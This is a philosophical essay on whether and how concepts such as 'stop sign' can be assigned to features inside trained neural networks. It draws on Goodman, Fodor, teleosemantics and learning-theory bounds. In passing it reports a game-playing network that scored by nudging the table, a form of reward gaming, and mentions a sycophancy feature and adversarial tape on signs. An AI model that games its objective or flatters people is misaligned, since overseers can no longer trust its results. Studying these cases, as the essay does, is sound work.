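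Proxies are a practical problem because they are often easier to detect than the thing they stand in for. Freiesleben gives the example of a concept activation vector for "basketball". If basketballs are the only orange objects in the example pictures, the vector may stand for "orange" instead. A researcher who has thought of this proxy can easily test for it with a picture of an orange. Narrower and wider concepts are also fairly easy to test for, since a researcher can look at things similar to the known cases.

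No such method exists for disjunctions. The second half of a disjunction can be anything, and knowing the first half doesn't help researchers find it. Polysemantic neurons behave this way, so the problem isn't confined to philosophers' examples, which tend to sound contrived. Freiesleben describes a unit in an image classifier for which researchers generated pictures that would activate it as strongly as possible. In different runs, the pictures seemed to show cat heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees.

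The philosopher Nelson Goodman used the concept "grue" to raise a puzzle about evidence. An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain time, or blue and not examined before then. Until that time, every examined emerald is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two hypotheses imply different colors for emeralds not examined by then. A network that receives only pixels has no access to the date, so a grue-like alternative to the concept assigned to one of its units has to switch at a boundary within the images, such as a brightness level that no training photograph exceeds.

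Nobody would seriously propose the brightness concept as a label, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it. It seems more complicated than "stop sign" because it has two parts, but Goodman showed that which concept seems more complicated depends on the words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the chosen time and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before that time and bleen otherwise, so "green" would seem more complicated to them.

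A researcher cannot state the hypothesis when the property has no name. Joshi and colleagues suggest that interpretability research may find structure that people need new words to describe. They also warn against reading human concepts into whatever a method produces. People have done this with topic models, which group documents by vocabulary, by giving meaningful names to arbitrary groups.

A feature may also not represent a concept at all. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the example of an SAE feature for sycophancy, and notes that a system, like a person, can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. The feature might then reflect a disposition of the model instead of representing anything. If it were active whenever the model flattered someone, those activations would fit either a concept of sycophancy or a disposition towards it.

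### The disjunction problem

If a feature represents whatever makes it fire, it can never be wrong. A stop-sign unit that also fires on the film poster would represent "stop sign or that poster", so firing on the poster would be correct.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, called this the disjunction problem. One of his examples was a person who sees a cow on a dark night and thinks "horse". The person is mistaken. But if a thought meant whatever causes it, this one would mean "horse or cow on a dark night", and the person would be correct.

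Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they interpret a score. Suppose the label "stop sign" has a precision of 0.9, so that one in ten of the inputs it covers fails to activate the unit. The unit may be an unreliable detector of stop signs or a perfectly reliable detector of something else. The score is the same in both cases because it measures how well the activations match a concept that the researcher supplied.

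One possible solution is to let the training period fix the content. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed something similar for learning in general. On his account, a state means what it responds to while the learner is being taught, and later responses to other things are errors. Fodor objected that those other things would have produced the same response during the learning period if they had been present.

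For a network, whether Fodor is right depends on how the engineers would have labeled the poster. If they had included it in the training data and marked it "no stop sign", training would probably have stopped the unit from firing on it, whereas the label "stop sign" would have reinforced the response. The actual training data contain no poster, so they do not show which label the engineers would have chosen.

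On Fodor's own solution, the unit represents stop signs if the poster activates it only because stop signs do, while stop signs would activate it even if the poster didn't. This is difficult to apply to a neural network. If the unit responds to a pattern of pixels that appears in both, both responses depend on that pattern and neither depends on the other. The pattern is then the best candidate for what the unit represents.

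### Cappelen and Dever's stop-sign detector

In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) use an example to examine the possibility that a network detects only an unknown pattern. They imagine a network called StopSignDetector, which makes a light blink when it classifies a photograph as showing a stop sign. Its designers trained it on photographs that people had sorted by whether they showed a stop sign.

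Cappelen and Dever believe that such outputs have content, but they consider an opponent's "No-Content-Just-Evidence" view, on which nobody needs to say so. On this view, the device's blinking is good evidence of a stop sign in the photograph because the device is reliable. People can act on this evidence without supposing that the blinking means "stop sign", much as they treat smoke as evidence of fire.

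Cappelen and Dever reply that the opponent has no right to call the device a reliable detector of stop signs, because anyone knows only that some structural property of the photographs, which they call S, makes the light blink. S is probably an enormously complicated relation among pixel values that no human mind could grasp and that human language may be unable to express. In training, most of the positive examples had S and most of the negative ones lacked it, but Cappelen and Dever do not think this is a good reason to expect the next stop sign to have it.

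Proponents of this argument support it with observations about real systems. If engineers train two networks on the same data using a partly random process, the networks may draw slightly different distinctions among new cases. If so, they must be detecting different properties, and those properties might be radically different even if the networks have disagreed on only a few cases so far.

The other observation is that small changes to an input, called adversarial perturbations, can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. A few pieces of coloured tape on a sign can be enough, as can a slight rotation or changes to pixels that people cannot see. Engineers call the resulting outputs misclassifications, but Cappelen and Dever point out that this word assumes the network was detecting stop signs. If it was detecting property S instead, the taped sign lacks S and the light correctly stayed off.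 This is the disjunction problem again, with S as the content that makes every response correct.

Cappelen and Dever underestimate the evidence for reliability because they consider only the training photographs. Engineers normally test a network on photographs they held back from training. Freiesleben admits that no general theorem guarantees good results for neural networks, but he regards their practical success as strong evidence that they come close to the best possible predictor as long as the data stay the same in kind. A good score on held-back photographs is therefore a reason to expect property S in further photographs from the same streets, but it is little evidence about signs with tape on them or signs in Japan.

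Cappelen and Dever do not regard their reply as conclusive. They conjecture that a satisfactory theory of when such a device is reliable would almost be a theory of content, so that the two approaches would merge.

Cappelen and Dever hold a form of externalism, the position that content depends on facts outside the system. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that gives loan applicants a score between 1 and 1,000. A bank trained it to match scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. The same initial program, trained on other data, could have learned to predict people's political affiliation. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the output is about credit risk because of the network's causal history, much as a name refers to a particular person because of how people came to use it. They conclude that content "cannot be found by looking at the internal computational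 structure of the system".

Other researchers are testing the opposite idea. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments on a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The experimenters scramble its neurons, then use only the relations between neurons to try to recover which digit each output neuron represents and which image position each input neuron represents. Success would show that the network's internal structure contains a lot of information about what its neurons represent. But telling a "seven" neuron from a "three" neuron is much easier than telling "seven" from a rival concept that covers the same training images.

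Externalism gives a fairly clear answer for StopSignDetector's light, because people sorted the photographs and "stop sign" already had a meaning in their language. It is less helpful for hidden units. In the book, a customer named Lucie asks what the number 13,483, produced by a neuron in the middle of SmartCredit, indicates about her. The bank answers that the number means nothing by itself and that the bank can learn something only from the network as a whole. Lucie doubts this, but no assessor ever gave that neuron a correct answer to match, so its causal history contains nothing like the old credit scores.

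### Proxies for concepts, and single units

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) neither attributes concepts to networks nor denies that they have anything like concepts. He thinks that networks contain functional concept proxies. A part of a network is such a proxy, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the same causal role as a concept would in every task in the set, but not in at least one task outside it.

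For example, a stop-sign unit might do everything that the concept "stop sign" would do in classifying American street photographs but fail on Japanese ones. Under Boge's definition, the same unit could also be a proxy for "red octagon" relative to the American photographs, because the two concepts would play the same role there. The definition therefore does not determine which concept to assign, but it has the advantage of requiring researchers to state the tasks for which a label holds.

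Boge doubts that networks have real concepts. He discusses a 2018 study by Bau and other researchers of a network that generates pictures. When they switched off units associated with trees, the pictures contained fewer trees, so the units had the right causal role. But other units produced vertical bars or greyish-violet smudges, and switching these off improved the pictures. A person would never learn to connect beds with violet smudges. Boge concludes that the network had probably learned correlations between groups of pixels, and that nothing in it meant "bed".

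One could reply that the network had alien concepts, perhaps including one for violet smudges. Boge finds this far-fetched, partly because of adversarial examples. If a police officer failed to recognise a wanted man wearing a little make-up, nobody would suppose that the officer had an alien concept of him. Other philosophers are more cautious because people in some experiments could predict the wrong label that a network would give to an altered picture. Boge answers that those experiments covered only a selection of adversarial examples. His argument shows how fragile the units' responses are, but whether a fragile response can still have content depends on the theory of content.

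Boge's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to subtle cues from its trainer. Networks can succeed in a similar way. One learned to outperform people at a pinball video game by nudging the table so that the ball kept triggering the same switch. On a real machine, that nudging would have ended the game.

In the reverse case, the "Actually Smart Hans" problem, a network may succeed because it has learned a general, scientifically important pattern for which no human has a concept. Boge illustrates this with SciNet, a network that learned to predict the motion of a pendulum. One of the three units in its narrowest layer followed the pendulum's damping constant, another followed its spring constant, and the third was barely active. Researchers could work this out because they already knew which quantities to plot the activations against. In a field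 where physicists lack the right quantities, they would see the activations without knowing what to compare them with. A labelling method that chooses from existing concepts would then assign either the nearest familiar concept or none.

Freiesleben believes that networks do learn such patterns alongside human concepts. A network that separates sweaters from shoes could use their shape, which defines them, or cues that people also use, such as shoelaces. It could also use a texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore, or an accident of the data set, such as the background. He argues that networks cannot rely only on accidents, because engineers can reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks with excellent results. He also cites a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues as evidence that networks use reliable patterns that people do not. He speculates that useful concepts of this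 sort far outnumber human ones.

He is much more sceptical of the claim that single units store human concepts. For him, a part of a network represents a concept only if it is active on instances of the concept and if removing or changing it takes away what the concept contributes to the network's predictions. He finds that the evidence from Network Dissection is weak on both counts:

- Even the best-matching units that Bau and colleagues displayed had an IoU of at most about 30%.
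- In one network, as many as 37 units matched "airplane", and only about a quarter of the concepts in the data set matched any unit at all.
- In a follow-up study, removing a unit reduced accuracy on the affected class by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

The small effect of removing a unit could also be due to redundancy. If 37 units carry the same information, removing one would do little harm even if all of them represented airplanes. Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 would also have only a minor effect, but this is a prediction. His doubts are also about single neurons, and SAEs were developed because researchers had come to share these doubts. His two conditions also apply to an SAE unit or a direction, but "stop sign" and "red octagon" could both meet them on the same photographs.

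### What the replies cost

Most people first reply to the argument that researchers should prefer simpler or more natural concepts. This rules out the brightness concept, at least for anyone who starts with ordinary words, but it doesn't support "stop sign". Philosophers call a concept a natural kind if it marks a division that exists regardless of people's goals. Chemical elements are a common example, whereas stop signs exist only because of traffic laws. "Red octagon" is simpler and arguably more natural, so the rule would favour this proxy over the label most researchers would choose.

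What is simple for a person may also not be simple for a network. If the network learns a texture more easily than a shape, preferring the label that seems simplest to people will lead to the wrong answer. A researcher who uses this rule needs evidence about that network's biases. Without it, the rule only makes researchers favour familiar concepts systematically, and Freiesleben already sees a strong confirmation bias towards human concepts in this research.

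Another reply is that people's practice fixes the content. The engineers meant "stop sign" when they sorted the photographs, and drivers rely on the device to find stop signs, so that is what its output means. This makes error possible again, because a taped sign is still a stop sign and the device has missed it. But researchers can then no longer use the label to predict what the network will do. The outputs of two devices that respond to quite different structural properties would both mean "stop sign", and a researcher who knew this still wouldn't know which device fires on table-tops.

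For hidden units, the only practice to appeal to may be that of interpretability researchers. If their use of a label gave the unit its content, the label could not be wrong, and they would have nothing to discover. Some philosophers appeal instead to the unit's history. They argue that the effects for which training retained the unit determine its content, as the effects for which natural selection retained a trait are said to determine its function.

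Researchers can also avoid saying what a feature represents, and report only which inputs activate it and what happens when they change it. Joshi and colleagues describe a similar movement called pragmatic interpretability, whose supporters judge methods by measurable results instead of trying to explain behaviour from a model's internals. This is enough for some purposes. If steering along a direction makes a model refuse harmful requests, an engineer may not care whether the direction represents harm, refusal or something else.

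If researchers stop assigning content to features, they can no longer say that a feature has misfired or that a model represented a situation wrongly. They also still have to choose between rival descriptions. If a report says only that a unit "responds to red octagons", anyone using it to predict the unit's behavior on a new street has to assume that the unit will respond to a red octagonal table-top and ignore a triangular stop sign. A report that the unit "responds to stop signs" fits the same observations but leads to the opposite predictions.

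## How trained features differ from evolved traits

Philosophers who think a unit's history determines its content take their model from biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. The two effects always occur together, but only pumping helped ancestral animals survive. Pumping is therefore the heart's selected function, the effect for which natural selection retained it, and the noise is a side effect.

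A heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping blood, because its function depends on what ancestral hearts did. A trait can also lose a function, as penguins' flippers did. They evolved from forelimbs that natural selection favoured for flight, but flying is no longer their function. Some philosophers therefore count only recent selection when they assign functions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains.

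Teleosemantics is a family of theories that explain what a state represents (its content) by the function it was selected for. In the simplest version, a state represents the thing that natural selection kept it for responding to. If a state in an animal's brain has the function of occurring when food is near, it is in error when it occurs without food, much as a heart malfunctions when it stops pumping. This account would give the stop-sign unit a standard of error, which a list of activations lacks. If training preserved the unit because it responded to stop signs, its firing on a red octagonal table-top is an error.

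Using selection history to assign concepts to learned features works only if that history favours one of several concepts that fit it equally well, and if training resembles selection closely enough to give units functions.

### The frog and the sorting toy

A frog snaps at small, dark objects that move across its field of view. In its natural surroundings many of these are flies, so the frog often gets a meal. As Shea notes in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), it will also snap at a pellet moving on the end of a fine wire. Some state of the frog's visual system links the sight to the snap, and that state could represent a fly, food, or just a small, dark, moving object. When the frog snaps at the pellet, it has misrepresented the pellet on the first two interpretations but represented it correctly on the third, even though it gets no food.

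Fodor used the example of the frog to argue that natural selection does not determine content. Suppose that flies and small, dark, moving objects were coextensive in the places where frogs evolved. Snapping at either was then equally useful, so we can describe the frog's mechanism as a detector of flies or of small, dark, moving objects. If the content depends on which description we prefer, nothing in nature determines it.

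In 1984, the philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to show how selection can distinguish between properties that always occur together. The toy is a closed cylinder with several levels, and the floor of each level has holes that get smaller towards the bottom. It contains balls of different sizes, with a different colour for each size, and the smallest balls are green. When a child shakes the toy, only the green balls reach the bottom. There is selection of green balls, but selection for smallness, because size alone determines which balls fall through, and a small red ball would have fallen through too.

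The usual reply to Fodor is that functions depend on selection for a property. Shea points out that a frog's prey helps keep it alive by being nutritious, not by being small and black. Even if the two properties had always occurred together, only the prey's being nutritious would explain why well-fed frogs left more offspring.

But this reply doesn't fully settle the content, because the fly's appearance also made a difference. Its darkness and movement caused the frog to snap, and its nutrients then fed the frog. Karen Neander, a philosopher of biology, compares this case to an antelope gene that changes the shape of the animal's haemoglobin. The new shape increases oxygen uptake, which lets the antelope move to higher ground, where it finds richer summer pasture, eats better and leaves more offspring. Natural selection favoured the gene for all of these effects. Similarly, the frog's mechanism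 responds to dark moving objects in order to catch flies, and catches flies in order to feed the frog.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this problem would remain even if many dark moving objects in the frog's habitat had not been food. More varied data would therefore not remove it, because it does not arise only when concepts are coextensive. Suppose engineers add some red octagonal table-tops to their photographs. The unit may still fire on them if later layers can tell them apart from signs. It then helps the network find stop signs by responding to red octagons, and both facts help explain why training preserved it.

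### What the frog's state represents

Ruth Millikan, a founder of teleosemantics, determines what a state represents by looking at the mechanism that uses it, which she calls the state's consumer. In the frog, the consumer is the system for catching prey. That system lasted because it fed frogs, and it fed them only when there was food where the tongue landed. On her account, the frog's state therefore represents food at that place.

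Millikan's critics reply that the consumer needed much more than food. A frog gained nothing from an infected fly, or from a healthy one if a crow stood nearby, so the content might have to be "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby". Millikan can exclude constant conditions such as gravity, because content includes only what varies along with the state. But infection and crows do vary, so she can't exclude them for that reason.

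Another objection uses imaginary animals called kimu. A mutation gives them a brain state that occurs in response to red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb the nearest hill each morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, since that is what made the state useful. Yet a kimu might be unable to recognise a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

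Neander instead asks what the detecting mechanism responds to. Natural selection can favour a mechanism only for a sensitivity it had, and the frog's visual system was never sensitive to nutrients. The frog's state therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and the kimu's state represents red. Errors are still possible but rarer. For example, a frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

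The difficulty for Neander is that the visual system also responds to the pattern of light on the retina, which is even closer to the state than the fly is. She answers that the system responds to the object by responding to the light, not the other way round. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, reports that many philosophers think this answer fails.

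Shea combines the two approaches. He starts with a task function, a result that a system produces reliably in varied conditions and that has a suitable history, which can be natural selection, learning from feedback, a contribution to the organism's survival or deliberate design. He then looks for the correlation that most directly explains how the system achieves the result. The frog's task is to catch a fly at a certain location. The correlation between the frog's internal state and flies at that location explains this directly, while the state's correlation with light on the retina explains it only because the light correlates with flies. "Fly" and "flying nutritious object" do equally well, so Shea doesn't choose between them and says that the frog represents something "flyish".

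He expects more definite contents in systems with more parts, because the contents of the parts have to fit together. In one example, a brain area has to judge either the colour or the direction of motion of dots on a screen. One state could represent that most of the dots are red or that the display is predominantly red. Another state represents which of these will bring a reward. Either interpretation works if we apply it to both states, but using a different one for each explains the choices poorly. For a neural network, this suggests assigning concepts to connected units together, whereas most current methods label one unit at a time.

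Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, separates two sources of indeterminacy using a dragonfly, whose target-detecting neurons help it catch its prey in about 95% of attempts. One source is the chain of causes that leads from a mosquito, through the light it reflects, to the neurons. The other is the mosquito's many properties, such as being small, nutritious and free of poison. Artiga thinks that Millikan's theory deals with the first source, because the dragonfly has to catch the mosquito rather than a pattern of light, but not with the second, because several of the mosquito's properties helped to explain each successful hunt. He also rejects the suggestion that the neurons represent all of the properties at once, since no scientist attributes that content to them.

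Artiga proposes his own version of teleosemantics to identify a single content, but Bergman argues that simple cases have no single content. Philosophers disagree about what a successful theory should conclude about the frog, and Bergman thinks the best explanation for this disagreement is that the frog's state has no single content. This is not a strong argument by itself, because people might also disagree if they had no reliable intuitions about frogs. Shea gives such intuitions little weight because they may be unreliable.

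*Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman, 2024) makes the position more precise by allowing a theory to assign a state a limited set of candidate contents. "Fly", "food" and "small, dark, moving object" may all belong to the set for the frog's state, but most other contents do not. Bergman requires such a theory to account for the contents that people ordinarily attribute and to preserve the usual roles of content, which include making errors possible and making sense of behaviour. He had earlier compared this indeterminacy to the vagueness of words such as "tall", but he now thinks the two are probably different phenomena.

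Bergman also describes a trade-off that the philosopher Manolo Martínez identified between the candidates. "Small, dark, moving object" is the most likely to be true when the state occurs, while "food" benefits the frog most when true. The probability that a label is true when the state occurs is the same as recall, which favours labels that are too broad.

These accounts differ in the same way over the stop-sign unit. Suppose it fires on red octagons and later layers use it to report stop signs. Millikan's approach favours "stop sign", because the later layers gave correct outputs when the photograph contained a stop sign. Neander's favours "red octagon", or some pattern of pixels, because that is what the unit responds to. Shea's probably gives "stop sign" if this unit largely determines whether the network reports one, but "red octagon" if it supplies a shape to another unit that also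 uses lettering and position. If Bergman is right, both concepts may belong to the unit's set of contents.

### Whether training is a kind of selection

Natural selection requires a population whose members differ in heritable traits that affect how well they survive or reproduce. Over many generations, the more successful variants become common.

Gradient descent usually changes a single network. It runs the network on a batch of training examples and calculates the loss L, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones. It then changes each weight w according to the rule

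w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss would rise if w increased slightly while the other weights stayed the same, and η sets the size of the step. If increasing a weight would raise the loss, the rule reduces that weight. Engineers call this calculation credit assignment because it attributes part of the error to each weight.

Gradient descent involves little variation compared with natural selection. It calculates which small change would improve a single network and makes that change, rather than building many slightly different networks and comparing them. Nothing dies out, since every weight remains with a new value. There is a sort of inheritance, because the network stays mostly the same after each step, but each parent has only one offspring, which has no siblings to compete with.

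Engineers practise selection when they train several networks and keep the one that performs best. This selection is between whole networks, so a unit could get a function from it only if the unit helped its own network outperform the others.

Training is not a form of natural selection, but teleosemantics may not require it to be. Animals also learn, and several philosophers have argued that learning gives brain states functions within a single lifetime. Without some such argument, the theory cannot easily explain how people can think about traffic lights, which played no part in human evolution.

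Dretske turned to learning because of a problem about bacteria. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The magnets have made an error if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north.

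In 1986, Dretske suggested that a state has a definite content only in a creature that can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. If a creature could keep learning new signs of low oxygen, there would be no fixed list of signs for the state to represent, so the state would have to represent low oxygen itself. The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, when the list is complete. Dretske later dropped the learning requirement for content in general but kept it for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

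Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, describe how learning could create a function in the brain. They imagine a rat in a new environment with edible red things and inedible blue things. Red things activate one neuron and blue things another, and both neurons connect to a third neuron that makes the rat eat. Eating red things brings a reward, so the connection from the "red" neuron survives and the other disappears. The surviving connection has the function of causing the rat to eat. On most versions of teleosemantics, its activity represents something edible, although on Neander's version it represents something red.

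The evidence cited for this comes from research on dopamine, a chemical messenger that some neurons release after an unexpected reward. One plausible hypothesis is that dopamine strengthens whichever connections between neurons were active when the animal took the action that led to the reward.

A critic objected in 2008 that selection requires copying, and that a connection that merely outlasts another has not reproduced. Waves wear down soft rocks on a beach sooner than hard ones, but nobody thinks the hard rocks have the function of being hard. The critic added that much human learning involves no competition. Someone who reads the name of a country's capital in a reliable book usually believes it without considering alternatives.

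Garson and Papineau deny that copying is necessary. They exclude the rocks because one rock's erosion doesn't affect another's, whereas connections in a brain compete. Changes in the brain can also build on one another. In zebrafish, a nerve fibre from the eye that wins a place in the brain can grow new branches and make further connections.

Their view is about brains, but it extends fairly well to gradient descent. They allow a function to arise when learning strengthens one group of connections more than another, which is close to what happens to a network's weights. The weights also affect one another, because once one unit has corrected an error, the gradient that would have shaped a second unit to correct it shrinks. Later changes also build on earlier ones. Credit assignment in a network is even more precise than the dopamine signal, because each weight receives its own gradient.

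Shea's account applies more directly. On his account, an output has a function if feedback from producing it helped give the system its present tendency to produce it. He doesn't require copying or competition, and he lets near misses count as feedback, as they do when a loss falls gradually. But this gives functions to the outputs of the whole network. A hidden unit gets its content from its contribution to those outputs, and the hidden units could contribute in many different ways and still produce the same outputs.

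People who reject all of this could still appeal to derived functions. Millikan's example is a chameleon whose skin matches a shade of yellow that none of its ancestors encountered. The colour-changing mechanism evolved to hide chameleons against whatever is behind them, so this yellow has the function of hiding this chameleon here. Engineers likewise give a network's training procedure a purpose. But such functions can be very unspecific. Shea says that when an animal learns only to associate two things, evolution determines at most that the association should track something useful. If engineers built a language model to predict text, the purpose of any one of its units is similarly unspecific. That purpose also depends on the engineers' intentions, so it cannot explain where content originally comes from.

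The history of an SAE feature includes the SAE's own training as well as the network's. Success in the SAE's training meant only reconstructing the network's activations using few units. If history determines content, an SAE unit that researchers label "stop sign" may represent something about the network's activations instead of stop signs. Connecting the unit to stop signs requires an argument that it corresponds to a direction the network itself was using.

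### What word vectors represent

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies Millikan's theory in detail to an algorithm that produces word embeddings, or word vectors. Umeå University's notice for a talk of the same title, on the same project, identifies the algorithm as Word2Vec, which dates from 2013. Word2Vec trains a small network to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

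Mallory concludes that these vectors describe facts about the contexts in which words appear, so the vector for "dog" is about the use of that word, not about dogs. A theory based on consumers naturally leads to this result, because the part of the algorithm that used the vector needed only information about which other words were likely to be nearby. Whether dogs bark mattered only through its effect on what people had written.

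Mallory classifies the vectors as "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for signals that both describe a situation and direct a response. A beaver's tail splash seems to be a clear example, because it signals danger and sends nearby beavers diving for cover. Mallory also argues that changes from one vector to another correspond to changes in what they represent, which would make the system of vectors more like a map than a list of names.

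Mallory's account distinguishes what a whole vector represents from what its features represent. Even if the vector for "dog" represents the contexts of that word, a direction shared by "dog", "cat" and "horse" could represent animals, words for animals, or contexts in which such words occur. All three may well apply to the same cases in the training text. The history Mallory describes seems to favour the third, but most interpretability researchers would not label the feature that way.

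This conclusion may not apply to every language model. Developers also train models by reinforcement, for example by rewarding a model when the program it writes passes its tests. The reward then depends on whether the program works, and not only on which words usually follow others. Features shaped by this later training might therefore have contents less closely tied to text.

### Differences that affect content

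Engineers can record a network's training data and run it through the network again, but most of what frogs' ancestors saw and ate left no trace. Philosophers simply assume that flies and dark moving objects were coextensive for those frogs, whereas anyone with access to the stop-sign unit's training set can check whether it contains a triangular sign. A good record makes the content easier to discover but not more determinate, because the frogs' past was just as definite as the network's. If the record contains no input that separates two concepts, it shows conclusively that the training data did not distinguish between them.

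The loss is a formula that someone wrote down, whereas fitness depends on everything that affects an animal's survival and reproduction. This makes some contents of trained units more determinate. Millikan's critics could ask whether the frog's state represents uninfected food with no crow nearby, because infections and crows affected how many offspring frogs had. Nothing that happens after the loss calculation affects a network's weights in that way. If a stop sign stood near a dangerous junction, the danger had no influence on the unit unless it changed the photographs or their labels. However, the formula usually refers only to the network's output, so it helps less in choosing a concept for a unit several layers earlier.

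Natural selection depended on what frogs actually caught, since a pellet doesn't feed a frog. In training, a network's output counts as correct if it matches the label, even if the label is wrong. A unit that responds to stop signs may therefore represent stop signs, or it may represent things that the people labeling the photographs would call stop signs. These interpretations differ whenever the labelers make a systematic mistake, such as overlooking signs half hidden by trees. In this respect, training on labels makes a unit's content less determinate than the frog's. Training on next-word prediction makes it even less determinate, because text depends on the writer's beliefs, habits and jokes as well as on the world.

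Natural selection continues to act on frogs, but a network's weights usually stay fixed once training ends. On theories that count only recent selection, the frog's state could gradually acquire a new function if its prey changed. A frozen unit keeps the function it had at the end of training, so its content is more stable. But Loewer's objection to Dretske also applies to the frozen unit. Because the network will learn no new ways of recognising stop signs, the unit's content could be a fixed list of pixel patterns rather than "stop sign". Further training would allow the list to grow, but it may also give the unit a different function.

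Biologists can't rerun the evolution of frogs with edible flies of another colour, although they can compare related species and watch bacteria evolve in a laboratory. Engineers can retrain a network on altered photographs, which is the best way to discover which property a unit developed in response to. This is like adding small red balls to Sober's toy and shaking it again. However, the retrained network has different units. Their behaviour is evidence about why the original unit developed, but it adds nothing to that unit's history and so cannot make its content more determinate.

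### Whether a finite history is the problem

A finite training set does not by itself show that trained features have less definite contents than evolved traits, because evolutionary history is finite too. Only so many frogs have ever lived, and each snapped its tongue a limited number of times. Throughout the frog's evolutionary past, "fly" and "fly, or drone of a type first built this year" applied to the same things. If finite data alone were enough to make a trained feature's content indeterminate, the same argument would apply to frogs, and probably to people.

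One philosophical answer to such rivals works equally well for networks. Shea points out that arbitrary disjunctions are poor explanations of why something happened. Frogs survived because they caught flies, and adding "or drones" doesn't improve this explanation. For the same reason, "stop sign or a certain film poster" is a poor explanation of how the stop-sign unit developed if the poster never appeared in training. Artiga regards concepts like Goodman's "grue" as a general problem for philosophy and doesn't think a theory of content should have to solve it. This seems a fair defence of teleosemantics, but it means that evolved traits have no special protection against these rivals.

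"Red octagon" is a more serious rival than the film poster because red octagons actually affected training, just as dark moving dots affected the frog. The frog's ancestors probably snapped at many dark specks that gave them no food, so their history included cases that distinguished "food" from "dark moving object". A unit whose training photographs never separated stop signs from red octagons has no such cases in its history, but engineers can add them to the next training set and choose which answers the network is trained to give.

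## What can be proved from a finite sample

Engineers can add photographs that separate "stop sign" from "red octagon" only if they have thought of both concepts. Investigators who examine a trained network are similarly limited, because they seldom know all the alternatives to a label. They have to hope that a large enough sample of inputs will rule out the alternatives. Fairly simple mathematics shows how many a sample can rule out, and which ones would remain however large the sample was.

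### Counting the concepts that remain

If an input consists of ten yes-or-no properties, such as whether a picture contains red, an octagon or lettering, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. A concept classifies each input as a case or a non-case, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible concepts, a number with 309 digits.

An investigator examines 1,000 of 1,024 possible inputs and finds a label that fits a feature on all 1,000. A concept can include or exclude each of the remaining 24 inputs, so 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 concepts agree with everything the investigator saw. For any unseen input, exactly half of these concepts include it. If every concept is equally plausible, the investigator has therefore examined about 98% of the possible inputs and learned nothing about the rest.

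The result is very different if we allow only certain concepts. Suppose a concept can require some of the ten properties to be present and others to be absent, and must ignore the rest. Each property then has three options, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 concepts. If the label is "red", no other allowed concept matches it on all 1,000 inputs, whichever 24 are missing, because even the closest alternatives, such as "red and octagonal", differ from "red" on 256 of the 1,024 possible inputs.

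The same 1,000 inputs are consistent with 16.8 million concepts in one case and only one in the other. The restriction accounts for the entire difference, and the inputs provide no evidence that the restriction is right.

### Differences that a sample can miss

Counting treats all possible inputs alike, but a street camera photographs some scenes far more often than others. Suppose a label and a rival disagree on a share e of the inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs. One random input misses the disagreement with probability 1 − e, so n independent inputs all miss it with probability

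(1 − e)ⁿ

If two concepts disagree on one input in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing no disagreement. With about 3,000 inputs, the chance falls to 5%. If the concepts disagree on a fraction e of inputs, an investigator needs roughly 3/e samples to have a 95% chance of finding a disagreement.

If e is 0, as it is for "stop sign" and "octagonal stop sign" where every stop sign is octagonal, the probability of missing the disagreement is 1 for every n.

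The formula also applies to many rivals at once, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If 1,000 rivals each disagree with the label on at least one input in a thousand, about 9,900 samples are enough to eliminate all of them with 95% probability, which is a little over three times as many as for a single rival.

These figures assume independent samples. Three thousand consecutive frames from one dashboard camera show much the same street, and may provide no more evidence than a few dozen photographs taken at random. An investigator who already has a rival concept in mind doesn't need random samples, because a single well-chosen input can distinguish that concept from the label.

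### A guarantee for a list of concepts

Yan and colleagues prove a similar result for labels that fit a feature imperfectly. They observe that labelling a feature is roughly the reverse of training a classifier, since part of the network is given and a matching concept has to be found. This lets them adapt theorems from statistical learning theory about how far a classifier's score on a sample can differ from its score on new data.

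The theorem assumes that the list of candidate concepts is finite and that the probing data are independent samples from a single distribution. A concept's true score is its score over that whole distribution. The theorem gives a margin r such that, with a chosen level of confidence, the sample score of every concept on the list is within r of its true score.

For accuracy, the proof takes only a few steps. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray. For one concept fixed in advance, the sample accuracy differs from the true accuracy by t or more with probability at most

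2e^(−2nt²)

(Here e is the base of natural logarithms.) But the investigator picks the winning concept because it scored well, and it may have been lucky. The guarantee therefore has to hold for all N concepts on the list, which multiplies the bound by N. Setting 2N·e^(−2nt²) equal to the acceptable risk δ and solving for t gives

t = √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

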